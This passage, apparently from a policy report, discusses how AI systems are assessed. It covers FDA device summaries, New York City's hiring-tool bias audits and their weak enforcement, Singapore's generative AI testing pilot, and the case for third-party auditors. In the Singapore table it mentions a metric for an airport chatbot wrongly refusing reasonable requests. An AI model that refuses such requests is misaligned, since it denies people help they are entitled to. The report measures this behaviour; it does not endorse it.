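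There is also a good argument against putting numbers in a standard that covers every sector. As with the broad frameworks, no single error limit would suit every use, and the number would be falsely precise because nobody would have derived it from the harm in a particular case.

Critics can reply that under process standards, an inspector may receive a risk policy, a test plan and a signed report, all in order, and still not know whether the system treats people acceptably. The presumption of conformity also makes such a system harder to challenge. Suppose the Commission eventually cites the risk management standard, and the supplier that chose a limit of 2.5 has followed every step. An authority that thinks a ratio of 2.04 is unfair would have to prove that the model breaks the law, with no figure in the standard to rely on.

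The authority could still challenge the reasoning behind the limit. If the supplier chose 2.5 because its model scored 2.04, that should be fairly obvious from the risk management file. But officials would have to repeat this slow work for each supplier, and two authorities might reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Limits for particular uses would avoid both problems. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product safety law together, and these standards could set numerical limits for, say, a type of medical scanner. EASA is already drafting more specific requirements for aviation. Stand-alone systems such as the benefits model have no product law to build on, so the Commission or a national benefits authority would probably have to set the limit.

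Whoever sets the limit decides how many needless reviews claimants should have to put up with, which is not a purely technical question. Much of the detail comes from committees whose work outsiders can't easily follow, and the full logging draft is available in CEN's catalogue only for purchase. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more open. Openness would matter even more if the remaining standards included limits, because claimants would then have as much reason as suppliers to comment on the drafts.

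## What has happened where such assessments were used?

The EU's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody knows how well they will work. Three other assessments have records that outsiders can examine: the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices that use AI, a New York City law on hiring tools, and a testing programme in Singapore. (Canada publishes its assessments too, but they don't reveal how many departments skip them.)

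### Public evidence about AI medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk. Most manufacturers only have to show that a new device is similar to one already on the market, while the riskiest devices need a more demanding approval. Manufacturers also submit a summary of their evidence, which the FDA publishes.

In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) examined 1,105 of these summaries, covering AI devices from 2021 to 2025, for evidence on the six principles of FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in health care. Software searched the summaries for keywords such as "bias" and "robustness". Seven researchers then read the passages it found to separate real evidence from passing mentions, and also checked summaries in which it had found no keywords. They gave each summary a yes or no for each principle.

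The researchers dropped 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence and calculated their percentages from the other 519. The percentages in the last column below are calculated from all 1,105.

| Principle | Examples of what counted as evidence | Summaries with evidence | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robustness | Stress tests; tests with noisy or missing data | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
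| Universality | Validation at several institutions or on outside data | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Usability tests; feedback from clinicians | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Comparisons between groups of patients; steps to reduce bias | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Logs; records of where the data and model came from | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Images that highlight what influenced an output | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

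Salih and colleagues report that 24.7% of summaries had no evidence for any principle, but counting the summaries they had already dropped raises the figure to about 65%. No summary had evidence for all six principles.

The evidence in the 519 summaries improved little overall over the five years. The share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Later summaries were no more likely than earlier ones to cover at least three principles.

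These results don't show that the devices are unfair or unreliable, or that the FDA approved them on poor evidence. A manufacturer may have run a test and left it out of the summary, and the FDA's reviewers also see confidential material. A "yes" is also limited evidence, because a summary that compared results for men and women would get credit for fairness even if the device worked much worse for women.

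The audit shows that hospitals can't learn much from the public summaries. Fewer than one in eight devices had a summary with any evidence relevant to whether the device works equally well for different groups of patients.

Salih and colleagues compared summaries by year and medical specialty, but not by the FDA's route to market. Their results therefore can't show whether manufacturers of riskier devices publish more evidence, as one might expect in a tiered system.

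### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, relies on a single kind of metric. Employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

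Impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This is the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb US agencies use to decide when a difference in selection rates may be evidence of discrimination.

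Local Law 144 specifies what to measure and how often, which is more than ALTAI or NIST's framework does. But it sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although other laws against discrimination would apply.

The metric can also miss large differences. If a tool gives candidates scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, 80 men and 20 women, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

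The benefits agency's model would also do well on this metric. If "selection" means that the model does not flag a claim for review, it selects 96.8% of claims in Group A and 93.6% in Group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.97. Yet legitimate claimants in Group B are twice as likely as those in Group A to be flagged for review.

### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied how employers responded in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers also emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

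The study found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Only 11 had published both. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent restaurants or warehouses.

Some of the 95% of employers probably used no such tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, so the figure does not show that they all broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, but outsiders can't see how much weight either gives the output. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

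When an employer has published nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". A regulator could avoid much of this problem by requiring employers to register every hiring tool, including those they consider exempt. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for providers that exempt their own systems.

The published results also looked suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

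An employer could have a financial reason to do this. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected candidates win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

Gerchick and colleagues later gathered a larger set of 116 audits that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough for it to count towards the 53%.

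Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and their impact ratio 0.53. If the tool instead advanced all 50 women, the ratio would be 1.2.

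Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants were missing. Under the most extreme assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others in sex and race, 28% would have been. An auditor who reported only the ratio would leave readers unaware of this uncertainty.

### How the city enforced the law

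In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Candidates also can't easily complain about a tool if the employer has not told them about it.

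The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The two official reviews differed this much even though the metric was defined and the audits were published.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department also has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division. The firm lists algorithmic decisions among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

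The law has changed some employers' behaviour, but not always in the way its supporters intended. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools altogether. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Candidates benefit from this only if human recruiters are fairer than the tools, and the law does not require anyone to measure bias in human decisions.

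### Singapore's testing pilot

Singapore tried a voluntary approach. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists applications ranging from an airport chatbot to a tool that summarises medical reports.

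The testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application. They tested the whole application, not only the language model inside it. Every application had to be in use or intended for use, and in most cases a person checked or acted on the output.

Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccurate or inconsistent output was the most common choice, followed by breaches of regulations or company rules, and by harmful or offensive content. Far fewer chose unfair bias. The testers then turned the risks into metrics for each application:

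| Application | Risk | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that screens job candidates | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, race and both together |
| Airport chatbot | Refusing reasonable requests | Share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered |
| Assistant for investigating money laundering | Inaccuracy | Whether names, dates and amounts are present and correct |
| Tool that drafts emails to bank clients | Inconsistency | Similarity of drafts that the tool writes from the same information |

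Each organisation began with a general list of concerns and worked out measures for its own case, which is close to what defenders of broad frameworks hope for. Only five of the applications went through standard benchmark tests. More often, testers wrote questions for the specific application, simulated unusual situations, or tried to provoke failures.

The testing also took a lot of work. Thirteen of the 17 organisations had serious difficulty finding suitable test data. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* warns, as a lesson from the pilot, that running tests and computing numbers is "the easy part". It was harder to decide which tests to run and what the results meant, especially when the output was free text with no single correct version.

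Even a standard metric could be defined in two ways. "Faithfulness", for example, can measure whether source documents support an answer, or only whether they don't contradict it. If the benefits agency's letter-writing assistant added an appeal deadline that appears nowhere in its sources, the letter would fail under the first definition but could pass under the second.

Almost every tester used a language model to judge some of the outputs, because people could not read them all. The testers first had to compare many of the model's judgements with those of human experts. The foundation found that organisations underestimated how much time experts would need to make these comparisons, choose risks, label data and interpret results.

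Softserve used one of the more useful techniques to test Changi General Hospital's application, which reads medical reports and recommends when a patient should return for another check. It compared the application's recommendations with an expert's. It also checked whether the application had extracted the right facts from the reports, and what the medical guideline would recommend given those facts. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the hospital knows which part to repair. The foundation considers this extra effort most suitable for high-stakes uses, and tiered assessment is based on the same reasoning.

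The pilot is good evidence about which parts of testing are difficult, but not about how well the applications worked, because the organisers deliberately did not ask to see the test results. The participants had also volunteered, so they were probably more willing than most companies to let outsiders examine their systems.

Singapore made the programme permanent in July 2025. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each round of testing lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report, but does not lead to regulatory approval. In January 2026, IMDA released version 1.0 of its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that draws on the pilot and on feedback from more than 60 companies. The pilot therefore changed the government's advice on testing, but companies can still decide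 whether to test and what to do about the results.

### Who should assess?

New York and Singapore both required assessors from outside the organisation, presumably because a company has an interest in a good result. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that outside assessors are more likely to be impartial and that the public has more reason to believe them.

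Outsiders can also supply expertise. A small company may have nobody who knows how to test a language model, and it would be wasteful for each such company to train someone. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave both reasons in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It estimated that 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but said that third-party firms were a relatively small part of that market. It said the market could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035.

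Trying to grow the assurance industry could conflict with the purpose of assurance, because a government with that aim may be reluctant to shut out weak assessors or publicise their mistakes. Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, ended in 2026, so its plans may not be current policy.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, describes five proposed forms of outside assessment in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026): audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, a single independent testing body, government approval before release, and assessors who work inside AI companies. The nonprofit warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It also considers New York's law too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

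Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor may have no other financial interest in the employer, but an auditor known for harsh reports could still lose business. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which it failed a tool. Clients may have kept failed audits private, which would mislead readers just as much.

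Pollution control offers better evidence on auditors' fees. In a 2013 paper, Duflo and colleagues described an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A regulator could copy this arrangement for AI, though repeating an auditor's measurements would be harder if the system had since changed.

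An outsider can test only what the company makes available. Most employers in New York rent their hiring tools, and Wright and colleagues point out that these employers and their auditors therefore usually lack access to the vendor's training data or software. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

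Testers had difficulty getting access even in Singapore, where everyone had agreed to take part. According to the AI Verify Foundation, ten testers used their own platforms, which were hard to install inside the other organisation's network in the time available. Outside testing was easier when the application accepted requests over the internet or the organisation could safely share its records. A regulator could make either of these a condition of approval.

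**Qualifications.** AI assessors have no generally accepted licence or exam. Participants in Singapore asked for accreditation, and Kim and colleagues say that training and accreditation processes are only just beginning. In 2026 the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the testing company Resaro recommended shared standards of competence for assessors, in a series of reports that includes *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*. Resaro would benefit from more demand for testing, but shared standards would also make it easier to exclude unqualified competitors, which buyers have good reason to want.

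Qualifications would probably have helped the city department that found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found 17. But well-trained auditors would still need to use judgement, and two of them could disagree about which groups to compare or how to treat missing data unless the rules were more specific.

An annual check can continue after it has stopped producing useful information. Local Law 144 lets auditors use test data if an employer has too few real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. With enough random scores, every group will do about equally well whatever the real tool does. The employer would then have an independent audit and a published table with good impact ratios, but candidates would learn nothing about the tool.

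The practitioners interviewed in Ireland and the UK had similar worries about security certificates. Part of the remedy is to ask what result would have changed an assessor's conclusion. An audit's good result is not evidence if the audit could not have produced a bad one. Regulators could also occasionally plant a known fault in a test system and see how many assessors find it, much as R-BED tests human reviewers with planted errors.

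### Do these assessments reduce harm?

The device audit, the studies of New York's law and the Singapore pilot do not compare harm with and without an assessment. Nor do they compare the quality of officials' decisions. Each leaves out something that such a comparison would need:

- Salih and colleagues counted what manufacturers made public. They did not look at patients' health or at whether hospitals chose better devices when they had more evidence.
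- Researchers in New York don't know which employers use hiring tools, or how fair hiring was before the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.
- Singapore's organisers did not see the test results and had no similar group of untested applications.

The three cases provide even less evidence about tiers. Local Law 144 requires the same audit for every tool it covers, whatever job the employer is filling. In Singapore, the participants decided how much testing to do. Only the FDA's device review has formal tiers, and the audit of the FDA's summaries did not compare the tiers.

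Kim and colleagues identify the same gap in the wider field. They consider a method effective only if using it causes the intended result, such as finding a system's problems, and write that most existing approaches lack evidence of this. Their method has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each group involved, a table for grading both the process and its results, and a template for the report. They tried it on a tool that labels business documents at a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, then interviewed six experts.

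The method found problems specific to each system, which is encouraging. But the researchers applied it themselves, and no other team assessed the same systems without it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a one-off audit might have found similar problems. They recommend larger studies that follow systems over time, since finding a fault protects housing applicants only if the agency fixes it.
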